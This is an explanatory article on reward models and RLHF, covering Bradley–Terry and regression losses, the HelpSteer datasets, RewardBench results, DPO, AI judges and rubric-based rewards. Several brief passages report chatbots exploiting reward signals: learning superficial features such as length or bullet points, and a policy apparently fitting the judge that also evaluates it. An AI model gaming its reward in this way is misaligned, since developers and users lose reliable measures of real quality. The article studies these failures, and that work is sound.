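At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Its last layer converts this list into a score for every token that could come next. To build a reward model, developers replace that layer with a much smaller one, which computes a single weighted sum of the numbers in the list. This sum is the reward. Wang and colleagues compute it from the list at the token that ends the response, when the model has processed the whole prompt and response.

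The rest of the network keeps what it learned from predicting text, so the reward model doesn't have to learn English or the physics of the sky from a few thousand pairs. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, both to save computation and because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. Scoring a response takes only about as much computation as generating one extra token.

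### The Bradley–Terry loss

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts two rewards into a probability. Each response gets a strength of *e^r*, where *r* is its reward and *e* is about 2.718. The probability that an annotator prefers A is A's share of the total strength:

P(A preferred) = *e^(r_A)* / (*e^(r_A)* + *e^(r_B)*)

Dividing the top and bottom by *e^(r_A)* gives:

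P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + *e^(−(r_A − r_B))*) = σ(*r_A* − *r_B*)

The sigmoid function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a reward gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the following loss, averaged over all pairs, where log is the natural logarithm:

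loss = −log σ(*r_preferred* − *r_rejected*)

Suppose the reward model gives Response A, the accurate but overlong explanation of the sky, a reward of 1.2 and the false Response B a reward of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 69% and the loss is 0.371. If the rewards were swapped, the loss would be 1.171. Training raises A's reward and lowers B's in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, here 31%. The adjustment shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero.

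The formula uses only the gap between the two rewards, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward model could therefore add any amount that depends only on the prompt to both rewards without changing its loss. No training pair contains both an explanation of the sky and a letter to a landlord, so training doesn't determine how the score of one should relate to the score of the other. A response with a reward of 4 may be worse than a response with a reward of 2 to a different prompt.

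The absolute rewards can therefore look strange. The best Bradley–Terry model in the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments gave rewards between −33.5 and 2.7 on a standard test, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards before reinforcement learning so that the annotators' example answers averaged 0.

### Three ways to treat preference strength

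The plain loss ignores how much better the preferred response was. Suppose the annotators recorded a strength of 2 ("better") for the sky pair, on a scale where 1 is slightly better and 3 is much better. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of using this number, *m*, with the plain loss:

| Loss | Formula | Value for the sky pair |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | −log σ(gap) | 0.371 |
| Margin | −log σ(gap − *m*) | 1.463 |
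| Scaled | −*m* × log σ(gap) | 0.742 |

The margin loss, which Meta used for Llama 2, subtracts the preference strength from the reward gap. With a strength of 2, the gap of 0.8 becomes −1.2, so the reward model incurs the plain loss for scoring the wrong response 1.2 higher. The loss falls to 0.693, the plain loss for a 50–50 guess, only when the original gap reaches 2. This treats the 2 on the annotation form as a distance in rewards, although it is only a code for "better".

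The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced, weights the pair as if it appeared twice in the dataset. It has no target distance.

The two losses differ most when the strength is high. Suppose annotators judged one response much better than the other. If the reward model puts that response ahead by 1, the margin loss is 2.127 and the scaled loss is 0.940. If it puts the response behind by 3, the margin loss is 6.00 and the scaled loss is 9.15. When the model is ahead by 1, the only way to lower the margin loss is to widen the gap, so that pair alone can't move the model away from its correct prediction, as Wang and colleagues worry a high loss could. A more likely problem is that training focuses on pairs the model already orders correctly and does less to fix the pairs it gets wrong.

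Scaling also gives slight preferences less influence. Wang and colleagues expect this to help because annotators probably make more mistakes on close pairs.

### Predicting the ratings instead

A regression reward model learns to predict the annotators' ratings by minimizing the squared difference between each predicted rating and the actual one. The sky responses had average helpfulness ratings of 2.67 and 1.33. If the model predicts 3.2 and 1.9, the order is right and the gap is almost right, but both predictions are too high, giving squared errors of 0.28 and 0.32. Training would lower both predictions, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't penalize this kind of error.

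The predictions therefore keep the meaning of the original scale. A score near 4 means a response is close to perfectly helpful, whatever the prompt. Wang and colleagues consider regression models the best type for filtering training data, because a developer can discard everything below a fixed score.

A regression model can also have one output per criterion. The HelpSteer2 models output five numbers, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so Wang and colleagues combined them into a "goodness" score:

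goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

If Response A scored 3, 4 and 4 on these criteria and Response B scored 1, 0 and 4, their goodness would be 6.95 and 2.45. The researchers chose the weights by finding which ones best separated good responses from bad ones on the RewardBench benchmark, not by deciding how much correctness ought to matter.

### Ratings and preferences on the same responses

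HelpSteer2's annotators gave both ratings and direct preferences for the same responses, which let Wang and colleagues compare the two training methods in 2024. They trained every reward model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and tested it on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks. Each task contains a better and a worse response, and the reward model succeeds if it scores the better one higher. The overall score averages four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

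| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
| Regression on all five criteria | 92.4 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

The best regression model and the best model trained only on pairs scored about the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than using all the information in it, including preference strength.

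Small differences in this table mean little. The researchers tried several learning rates, saved several versions of each model and reported the version that scored highest on RewardBench itself, so a gap of half a point could come from selection or chance. The training data also differed somewhat, because the Bradley–Terry models learned only from pairs with an agreed winner, while the regression models could also learn from responses with equal ratings.

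Other experiments also support the combined method. When the researchers made the second-stage pairs by subtracting ratings, the score was 92.9, no better than regression alone, so the direct preferences seem to have added information that the ratings lacked. Training in the reverse order, on pairs first and then ratings, gave only 92.2, perhaps because Bradley–Terry rewards can be far outside the 0-to-4 range that regression requires.

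Filtering the preferences strictly also seems to have helped. The score fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when the researchers kept the most disputed tasks, and to 92.3 when they also stopped discarding outlying annotations.

### Why the extra criteria did not help

Even with its best weights, the five-criterion model scored 0.6 points below the helpfulness-only model on RewardBench. It should have had an advantage, because Wang and colleagues chose those weights on RewardBench itself, trying values from −1 to 1 for every criterion. The weights are unlikely to be the problem, since the search could have set four of them to 0 and left only the model's prediction of helpfulness. Learning five targets at once may have made the model slightly worse at predicting helpfulness, or the difference may be noise.

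The extra ratings also added little information about quality, since correctness closely tracked helpfulness and nearly all responses were coherent. Complexity and verbosity ratings could still help a reward model separate length from quality. The five-criterion model did score higher in the hard chat category (85.5 compared with 84.2), but it scored lower in the other three categories.

RewardBench also can't measure the main practical benefit of separate outputs, which is that a developer can see why a response scored badly and change the weights later.

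Extra criteria can improve predictions when they measure something the others don't. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, nine criteria for the general quality and form of a response predicted people's choices 67.0% of the time, and three criteria for its use of personal information predicted them 62.5% of the time. All twelve together reached 72.8%. The two largest weights were for more headings and greater length, so weights learned from people's choices can also reproduce a preference for superficial features.

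### More data and harder tests

NVIDIA's next dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference (2025), contains 40,476 comparisons, more than four times as many as its predecessor. It adds science, programming and 13 languages other than English, which HelpSteer2's annotators had skipped or covered only lightly. Wang and colleagues again used the scaled loss, but stopped using RewardBench because the best models had scored above 95% on it and some of its tasks contained shortcuts. In the mathematics tasks, for example, correct and incorrect responses used different formats for the final answer, so a reward model could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

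The researchers used two harder benchmarks instead. RM-Bench includes responses that differ by as little as one wrong word and varies their length and formatting. JudgeBench tests whether a model can identify correct answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| HelpSteer3, English parts | 79.9 | 73.7 |
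| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer3, everything | 78.5 | 68.9 |

Training on all the data gave worse results than training on either part alone, apparently because the two parts trained the model to treat response length differently. The English reward model scored a short correct response above a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect response was longer. For the multilingual model, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

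The annotators' criteria also affected the results. A reward model trained only on the programming comparisons did poorly on the benchmarks' programming tasks, where only correctness counts. The annotators had also considered comments and coding style, which matter to working programmers.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original benchmark with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased and from real users. In most tasks, the reward model has to pick one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. The best overall score in the paper was 84.1, from a specialised reward model with only 8 billion parameters, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 at 76.5. Scores were lowest on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter,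 where the leading model got only 66.3% of tasks right.

RewardBench 2 also tests how a reward model scores equally good answers, a tie that a preference pair can't express. If a user asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally good. A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the differences among the correct answers. Otherwise, reinforcement learning could push a chatbot towards always saying "red".

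### The return of written critiques

In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to imitate annotators' written justifications for preferring one response to another. Given two responses, the model generated a comparison and then the winner. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, below every model in the earlier table. A version trained to output only the winner scored 90.0. The researchers cautioned that they had only about 6,600 tasks and that the justifications had no fixed format.

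Generative reward models, which write before judging, have since improved greatly, mainly through a different training method. The model writes its own explanation and receives a reward when its verdict matches the annotators', rather than learning to imitate people's explanations. In 2025, Wang and colleagues trained such models on HelpSteer3-Preference and reached 84.2 on RM-Bench and 75.1 on JudgeBench, slightly above their best conventional reward models. Averaging 32 attempts raised the scores to 85.5 and 78.6. The method worked only when they started from a model already trained to reason before answering, not from an ordinary chatbot model. A single judgment also took more than 100 times as much computation as a conventional reward, a serious drawback when training requires scoring huge numbers of responses.

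A reward model that is rewarded only for its verdict can earn the reward by guessing, since a guess between two responses is right half the time. It can also pick the right response for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who says that their presentation went terribly and two responses, one sympathetic and one clinical. The reward model correctly picks the sympathetic response, but only because of its bullet points.

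To measure how often this happens, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write reference explanations, then checked whether other models' explanations gave the same main reasons. When GPT-5 in its reasoning mode picked the right response on HelpSteer3 data, its reasons didn't match the reference 11.7% of the time. For RRM-32B, a specialised reward model, the rate was 59.0%. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, 5.6%, but it had written the references itself. For two of the three datasets, it was also given the correct label before writing them, so the references may not reflect the annotators' reasons.

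Training a model on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. When Lai and colleagues rewarded the model only if both its verdict and its reasons were right, accuracy reached 76.3% and that share fell to 29.2%.

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returned to human critiques. Only 12,000 of its 60,000 training pairs came with critiques, all from HelpSteer3. A helper model learned from these critiques to write a short rubric for each pair, listing the points a good comparison should cover. A second helper marked each point as correctly covered, missing or misstated. For the sky pair, the rubric might have four points: A's explanation is true, B's is false, A breaks the word limit, and B keeps to it.

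The score for a critique depends on the number of points that it covers correctly (*m*), misses (*u*) and misstates (*e*):

*q* = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

A critique that covers two of the four points, misses one and misstates one scores 4/7, or about 0.57. A wrong verdict earns 0, and a correct one earns 1 plus a bonus proportional to *q*. If every attempt at a pair reaches the wrong verdict, the training system shows the model which points one of its critiques missed or misstated, without revealing the correct verdict, and has it try again. The finished reward model works without either helper.

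Li and colleagues tested this method with two base models and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks:

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reward for correct verdicts | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Imitation made the smaller model slightly worse, which fits the disappointing result from 2024. Human critiques appear more useful as a source of criteria than as text to copy. But an AI model, Qwen3.7-Max, extracted the reference rubrics from the critiques, so some of the improvement may come from its knowledge rather than the annotators'.

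### From the reward to the policy

During reinforcement learning, the policy earns the reward model's score minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a response *y* to a prompt *x*, Ouyang and colleagues calculated this as:

*r(x, y)* − *β* × log(*π(y|x)* / *π_start(y|x)*)

Here *π(y|x)* is the probability that the policy gives this response, *π_start(y|x)* is the starting model's probability, and *β* (beta) sets the size of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the penalty is called a KL penalty.

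Suppose Response A has a reward of 1.2 and the policy is now 20 times as likely to produce it as the starting model was. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with a *β* of 0.1 the penalty is 0.3, leaving a reward of 0.9. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed some ordinary text prediction into the training, because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at tasks such as translation and reading comprehension.

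The arbitrary offset in Bradley–Terry rewards can cause a problem at this stage. If one prompt's rewards are all around −15 and another's are around 0, the first prompt's responses aren't necessarily bad, and the algorithm has to account for that. PPO, the algorithm Ouyang and colleagues used, trains an extra model to predict the expected reward. A version of an older algorithm, REINFORCE, generates several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others, so any offset cancels out.

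### Training on pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on preference pairs and skips the separate reward model. It relies on the fact that the penalised objective above has an exact solution. The best possible policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by a factor that grows with the reward:

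*π(y|x)* = *π_start(y|x)* × *e^(r(x, y)/β)* / *Z(x)*

*Z(x)* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the equation gives the reward in terms of the policy:

*r(x, y)* = *β* × log(*π(y|x)* / *π_start(y|x)*) + *β* × log *Z(x)*

Nobody can calculate *Z(x)* in practice, because it covers every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it disappears when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the gap into the Bradley–Terry loss gives:

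loss = −log σ(*β* × [log(*π(A|x)* / *π_start(A|x)*) − log(*π(B|x)* / *π_start(B|x)*)])

At the start of training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so the loss is 0.693. With a *β* of 0.1, doubling the probability of Response A and halving that of Response B lowers the loss to 0.626. Developers can add a margin or scale the loss by preference strength, as they can for a reward model.

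DPO is simpler and cheaper. In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, it took a quarter of the computation of REINFORCE, without counting the cost of training the reward model. But it learns only from the responses in the dataset, so nothing corrects new mistakes that the policy starts to make. Wang and colleagues compared the methods on three tests, each with a version of GPT-4 as the judge:

| Training method | MT Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard |
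|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct) | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO, scaled loss | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 |

REINFORCE performed far better, while DPO improved two scores and slightly lowered the third. But the ranking of DPO and PPO varies between experiments. In the earlier HelpSteer2 experiments, Wang and colleagues got 41.8 on Arena Hard with DPO and 39.9 with PPO.

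Developers can also repeat DPO on fresh responses. In the same HelpSteer2 experiments, the policy generated ten responses to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a new preference pair. This gives DPO examples from the current policy, but it requires a reward model, which DPO otherwise doesn't need.

### Does a better benchmark score mean a better chatbot?

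Benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to which of several good reward models will produce the best chatbot. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse chatbots.

Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. They used each one to train the same small chatbot model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. RRM-32B was also much more likely to pick the right response for the wrong reason. This may explain the collapse, since a chatbot can learn to produce whatever superficial feature earns the reward, but the two reward models differ in other ways too.

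The HelpSteer3 experiments gave another mismatch. The multilingual reward model had the highest RM-Bench score of the conventional models, but it produced the weakest of three chatbots:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Chatbot's Arena Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| Multilingual | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| NVIDIA's 2024 model | 70.7 | 66.9 | 80.7 |

The chatbot scored 62.4 before this training, so all three reward models raised its score. The ranking of the three may be partly due to the test. AI judges tend to favour longer responses, and the English reward model favoured length much more strongly than the multilingual one. A chatbot trained to write longer responses could therefore do well on Arena Hard without being more useful.

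The best choice of reward model also depends on how a developer uses it. In best-of-N sampling, a chatbot generates several responses and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with best-of-N results but were a weaker guide to PPO results. PPO results could be much worse if the reward model and the policy came from different model families, so the highest-scoring reward model isn't always the right choice. But when Li and colleagues used a Gemma reward model to train a Qwen chatbot, the EnGRICH version still improved the chatbot on all three of their tests, including a rise from 84.8% to 87.1% on the instruction-following test IFEval. The reward model trained only on correct verdicts lowered the chatbot's original IFEval score to 83.7%.

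Tests of individual taste have the same problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models by how well they predicted personal preferences, then ranked the chatbots trained on them with PPO. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older benchmarks. All the published correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the researchers had compared only six reward models. With so few models, a correlation of 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

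Part of the difficulty is that accuracy counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings don't harm reinforcement learning and a few help it. The paper also introduces versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These usually predicted the resulting chatbot's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

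## Can AI judges apply the rubric instead of people?

Developers can use an AI judge at two points in RLHF. Before training, the judge can fill in the annotator's form, and developers can turn its scores into preference pairs, which they can inspect and filter before use. During training, the judge can score each response the policy generates, which may make a separate reward model unnecessary. But these scores change the policy straight away, and there are too many for people to check.

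### Scores that become preference pairs

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, had GPT-4 do the annotators' work on a large scale. They took about 64,000 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- instruction-following;
- truthfulness, meaning that the response fits the prompt and the facts and doesn't contradict itself;
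- honesty, meaning that the response expresses doubt where the model doesn't know;
- helpfulness.

For the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt together, to hold them to the same standard. It used a written description of every score level and gave a reason for each score. The dataset yields about 340,000 preference pairs, nearly 50 times as many as NVIDIA obtained from people for HelpSteer2-Preference.

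The researchers averaged the four scores and trained a reward model on the averages. The model predicted people's choices 66.8% of the time, averaged over four datasets of human preferences. Adding existing human preference data to the training raised this to 71.0%. When the researchers replaced the averages with a single overall score from GPT-4, accuracy fell to 69.9%. Separate criteria may have helped, but the difference could also be because GPT-4 gave the overall scores to one response at a time.

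### Which pairs are worth judging?

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) kept the four criteria but looked for the most useful pairs of responses to judge. They had 30 models respond to each prompt. A reward model, which they updated after every batch, predicted a range for each response's quality. One of their methods, DeltaUCB, then picked the two responses whose quality could plausibly differ most, and the response the judge scored higher became the preferred one.

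With this method and a similar one, DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better chatbot than DPO on 60,000 pairs picked at random or by UltraFeedback's original rule. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the results of the full dataset. The reduction in scoring work is partly hypothetical, because the researchers had the judge score every response in advance to compare selection methods.

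Methods that selected for the best responses did worse than picking at random. In the pairs one of them chose, the winners averaged 4.86 on the judge's scale and the losers 4.58, compared with 4.71 and 2.11 for DeltaUCB. A model seems to learn more from a good response paired with a bad one than from two good ones, perhaps because the judge is less likely to get the order wrong.

The researchers also tried doing without a judge, by pairing a response from a large Qwen model with one from a tiny Qwen model and assuming the large model's was better. The chatbot trained on these pairs had the highest average over four tests, although its lead came mostly from AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge. A reward model trained on the same pairs scored only 39% on RewardBench 2, compared with 63% for DeltaUCB. So using a judge added little for DPO on these common tasks but helped reward modelling a lot.

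### When the scores tie

AI judges tend to favour high numbers, and a judge that gives every decent response a 5 can't say which is best. Melikidze and colleagues got finer scores by using the probability that the judge assigned to each possible score:

score = 1 × *p₁* + 2 × *p₂* + 3 × *p₃* + 4 × *p₄* + 5 × *p₅*

If the judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 5, 30% to a 4 and 10% to a 3, the response gets the weighted average, 4.5. Scoring this way eliminated ties, which had occurred in 14.7% of pairs with whole-number scores.

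Breaking ties is useful only if the right response comes out ahead. In the researchers' main comparison, the judge scored the preferred response higher in 75.4% of pairs with whole numbers and 76.7% with probabilities. These figures imply that the share of pairs it ranked in the wrong order rose from about 10% to 23%, so most of the extra decisions were mistakes. Probabilities did better in other tests, raising the judge's RewardBench 2 score from 69.8% to 74.4% and its agreement with human annotators on AlpacaEval 2 from 60.4% to 62.7%.

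Many of the ties returned when the judge reasoned before scoring. For 88% of prompts, it then put all the probability on one score for each criterion of both responses.

*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) deals with ties by training reward models. Its rubrics for Chinese legal text, written with legal experts, cover style, legal elements (the parties, facts, statutes and decision) and the chain of reasoning. A program scores style by comparing a response with real court judgments. An AI judge scores the legal elements, and it scores the reasoning when a task has no prescribed steps.

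These scores were often identical for responses of different quality, so the researchers made preference pairs only from responses with different scores. They then trained a Bradley–Terry reward model for each of the three areas. Although no pair compares tied responses, a reward model can still separate them because it outputs a continuous number and generalizes from the other pairs.

The researchers tested each method by having it choose between responses. For style, it had to pick the genuine legal text over a model's version. For the other two areas, it chose one of five models' responses, and the table gives the quality of its choices:

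| Method | Style | Elements | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice or average response | 50.0 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Rubric scores | 79.0 | 60.3 | 47.8 |
| Reward model trained on rubric pairs | 81.8 | 66.3 | 50.5 |
| General-purpose reward model | 78.5 | 68.0 | 50.2 |

The reward models did better than the rubric scores they were trained on. The evidence that the legal rubric was responsible is weaker, because a general-purpose reward model did about as well without it, though that model was trained on far more data. In reinforcement learning, the legal reward models raised the policy's score on legal elements from 60.6 to 66.7, while rewarding only correct final answers raised it to 60.9.

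### The checklist as the reward

Developers can also use the judge's verdicts directly as the reward, without preference pairs. RIFL does this for instruction-following. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards add an AI judge's findings to an ordinary reward. *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper from Scale AI, extended the approach to medicine and science, with about 20,000 prompts in each field.

GPT-4o wrote the medical checklists and o3-mini the scientific ones, using a reference answer in place of an expert's guidance. The average checklist has 7.5 items. In one example, a doctor needs to know how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. On the checklist, recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours is essential, explaining why the patient shouldn't get the full calculated amount at once is important, and interpreting one of the blood results is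 optional.

The researchers tested two ways of turning a checklist into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides on each item separately and a formula combines the verdicts:

reward = (*w₁c₁* + *w₂c₂* + … + *w_kc_k*) / (*w₁* + *w₂* + … + *w_k*)

Each *c* is 1 if the response meets the item and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *w* is 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between long and short checklists.

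An invented checklist for the painkiller question shows how this works:

| Item | Weight | Refusal | Bare answer | Answer with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 4,000 mg as the daily maximum | 1.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Warns that cold remedies may contain the same drug | 0.7 | No | No | Yes |
| Says how far apart to take doses | 0.3 | No | No | No |
| Avoids implying that the limit is safe for everyone (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | No | Yes |
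| **Reward** | | **0.31** | **0.34** | **0.90** |

The best answer scores well above the others, but the refusal scores almost as high as the bare answer. The rubric gives credit for avoiding each pitfall, so a response can get that credit by saying nothing.

In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole checklist, including its labels, and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10. The researchers then rescale that rating to between 0 and 1.

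An automatic check of a mathematical answer is a special case of the explicit formula, with one item and a weight of 1. Such checks don't reward good reasoning, so rubrics can supplement them. Chen and colleagues describe a project that used automatic checks for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions, and got better results than with either alone.

### HealthBench and the 31% gain

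HealthBench, the main test for the medical models, has 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by physicians, or nearly ten per conversation. For science, the researchers used GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (ICLR 2026), GPT-4o mini served as the judge for training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model generated 16 responses to each prompt, and the training algorithm, GRPO, favoured those with above-average rewards. Implicit aggregation worked best. The paper reports gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over training with a judge that simply rated each response from 1 to 10. These are relative gains, so a 31% improvement on a score of 20% would bring it to about 26%, not 51%.

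GPT-4o mini also judged the HealthBench responses in the evaluation, so the policy may partly have learned to write responses that this judge scores highly. That can't explain the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond, where answers are either right or wrong.

The comparison with direct rating also favours the checklists in another way, because reference answers shaped them and the direct judge had no reference. A separate experiment helps to distinguish the two effects. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

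| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated checklist, written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Generated checklist, written from a reference | 35.9% |
| Human-written checklist | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer produced almost two-thirds of the total improvement. Turning the reference into a checklist added another 4.2 points. A checklist written without a reference did about as well as a rating with one, so the checklist format seems to help too. A general rubric used for every prompt did worse than prompt-specific ones because it missed what each question required.

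Weights seem to matter less than which items are on the list. The model scored 37.2% with complete checklists and 38.8% when the importance labels were removed. Removing the pitfalls also left the score at 37.2%, but keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9%. An apparently similar set-up scored 35.9% in one experiment and 37.2% in another, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

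### Learning rubrics from preferences

Several research groups have tried to recover the criteria that a preference pair leaves out.

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues showed a language model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, and had it write criteria that explain the difference. In their example, the prompt asks for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you." The preferred response is "I was not delighted to hear from you" and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you." The resulting rubric has a hard rule that the response must put the sentence in the negative, and broader principles such as keeping the rest of the meaning.

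The researchers then had the same model judge the pair using the new rubric, and discarded the rubric if the model picked the wrong response. With the remaining data, they trained one model to write rubrics from a prompt alone and another to apply them. Together, the two models averaged 70.1% on a set of preference tests, compared with 61.7% for the best existing judge of about the same size.

This filter can only be as good as the labels. If annotators had preferred the short, false explanation of the sky, a rubric that rewarded keeping to the word limit and ignored accuracy would have passed. Many of the labels, including UltraFeedback's, came from AI, so the rubrics don't purely reflect human preferences.

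Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, found that a bad rubric can be worse than none. They had two small models write rubrics for themselves and used GPT-5 to pick out good and bad ones for 300 difficult pairs:

| | No rubric | Good rubric | Bad rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on whether they distinguished the preferred response from the rejected one, so some of this difference follows from how the researchers defined quality. The difference still shows that the judges relied on bad rubrics instead of ignoring them.

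Their method, C2, uses preference labels to find out which rubrics help. For each pair, a model writes 16 rubrics, and the researchers measure how each one changes the judge's margin:

margin = log(probability of the correct verdict / probability of the wrong verdict)

Suppose that without a rubric, the judge gives the correct verdict a 40% probability, which is a margin of −0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 70% gives a margin of 0.85 and counts as helpful. One that lowers it to 20% gives a margin of −1.39 and counts as misleading. The rubric writer learns to produce helpful rubrics, while the judge learns to recognise misleading ones and decide without them.

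With Qwen3-8B, C2 averaged 78.5% on four preference tests, compared with 74.7% for a similar judge without rubrics. C2's score matched the result with rubrics from a model four times as large. With the weaker Tulu3-8B, C2 reached only 58.3%, compared with 70.4% with the larger model's rubrics. A model's own ability therefore seems to limit the rubrics it can learn to write.

### Do generated rubrics match what experts would write?

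In the HealthBench experiment, training with generated checklists worked about as well as training with human-written ones, as long as the generator had a reference answer. The two kinds of checklist may still have contained different items.

Liu and Wang (2026) argue in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* that a rubric based on the difference between two responses can miss whatever the responses have in common. For example, if two letters to a landlord both omit the Friday deadline, comparing them won't suggest the deadline as a criterion. In their system, ReVeR, a language model writes the rubric from the prompt alone. They used preference labels only to filter the training data, keeping examples in which the preferred response scored higher.

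The generators were tested on prompts for which experts had written rubrics, 419 from ordinary chat and 123 about instruction-following. ReVeR produced 31% of the experts' criteria for chat and 47% for instruction-following. A generator trained on OpenRubrics produced 29% and 44%, but it also added many more criteria that no expert had written. Some of those additions may be sensible, but even the better generator missed more than half of the experts' criteria. RIFL's generator, trained on thousands of expert rubrics, came much closer to matching the experts on its own test.

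Liu and Wang then trained ReVeR's generator further, rewarding it whenever its rubric ranked the preferred response higher. Average accuracy on preference tests rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but the rubrics matched the experts' criteria less closely, with F1 scores falling from 32.1 to 27.0 for chat and from 46.3 to 38.1 for instruction-following.

During training, the rubric generator got no reward when two responses tied, as they do when both meet a yes-or-no requirement. General principles, such as accuracy, are scored from 0 to 100, so they break ties more often. The generator therefore wrote more of these principles and fewer firm requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish.

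### How reliable are the judges?

In 2023, GPT-4 agreed with student annotators about as often as the students agreed with each other. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of responses, with ties allowed, so guessing would produce 33% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, while the students agreed with each other about 56% of the time. GPT-4 matched the students' majority verdict in 68.6% of cases.

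An AI judge's average result can be close to that of human judges even when their results on individual tests differ widely. The researchers trained a chatbot with their reward model and compared it with older OpenAI models on three tests. The chatbot's average win rate was 67.3% when GPT-4 judged and 64.3% when the students did. But on one test GPT-4's figure was 11 points lower than the students', and on another it was almost 15 points higher.

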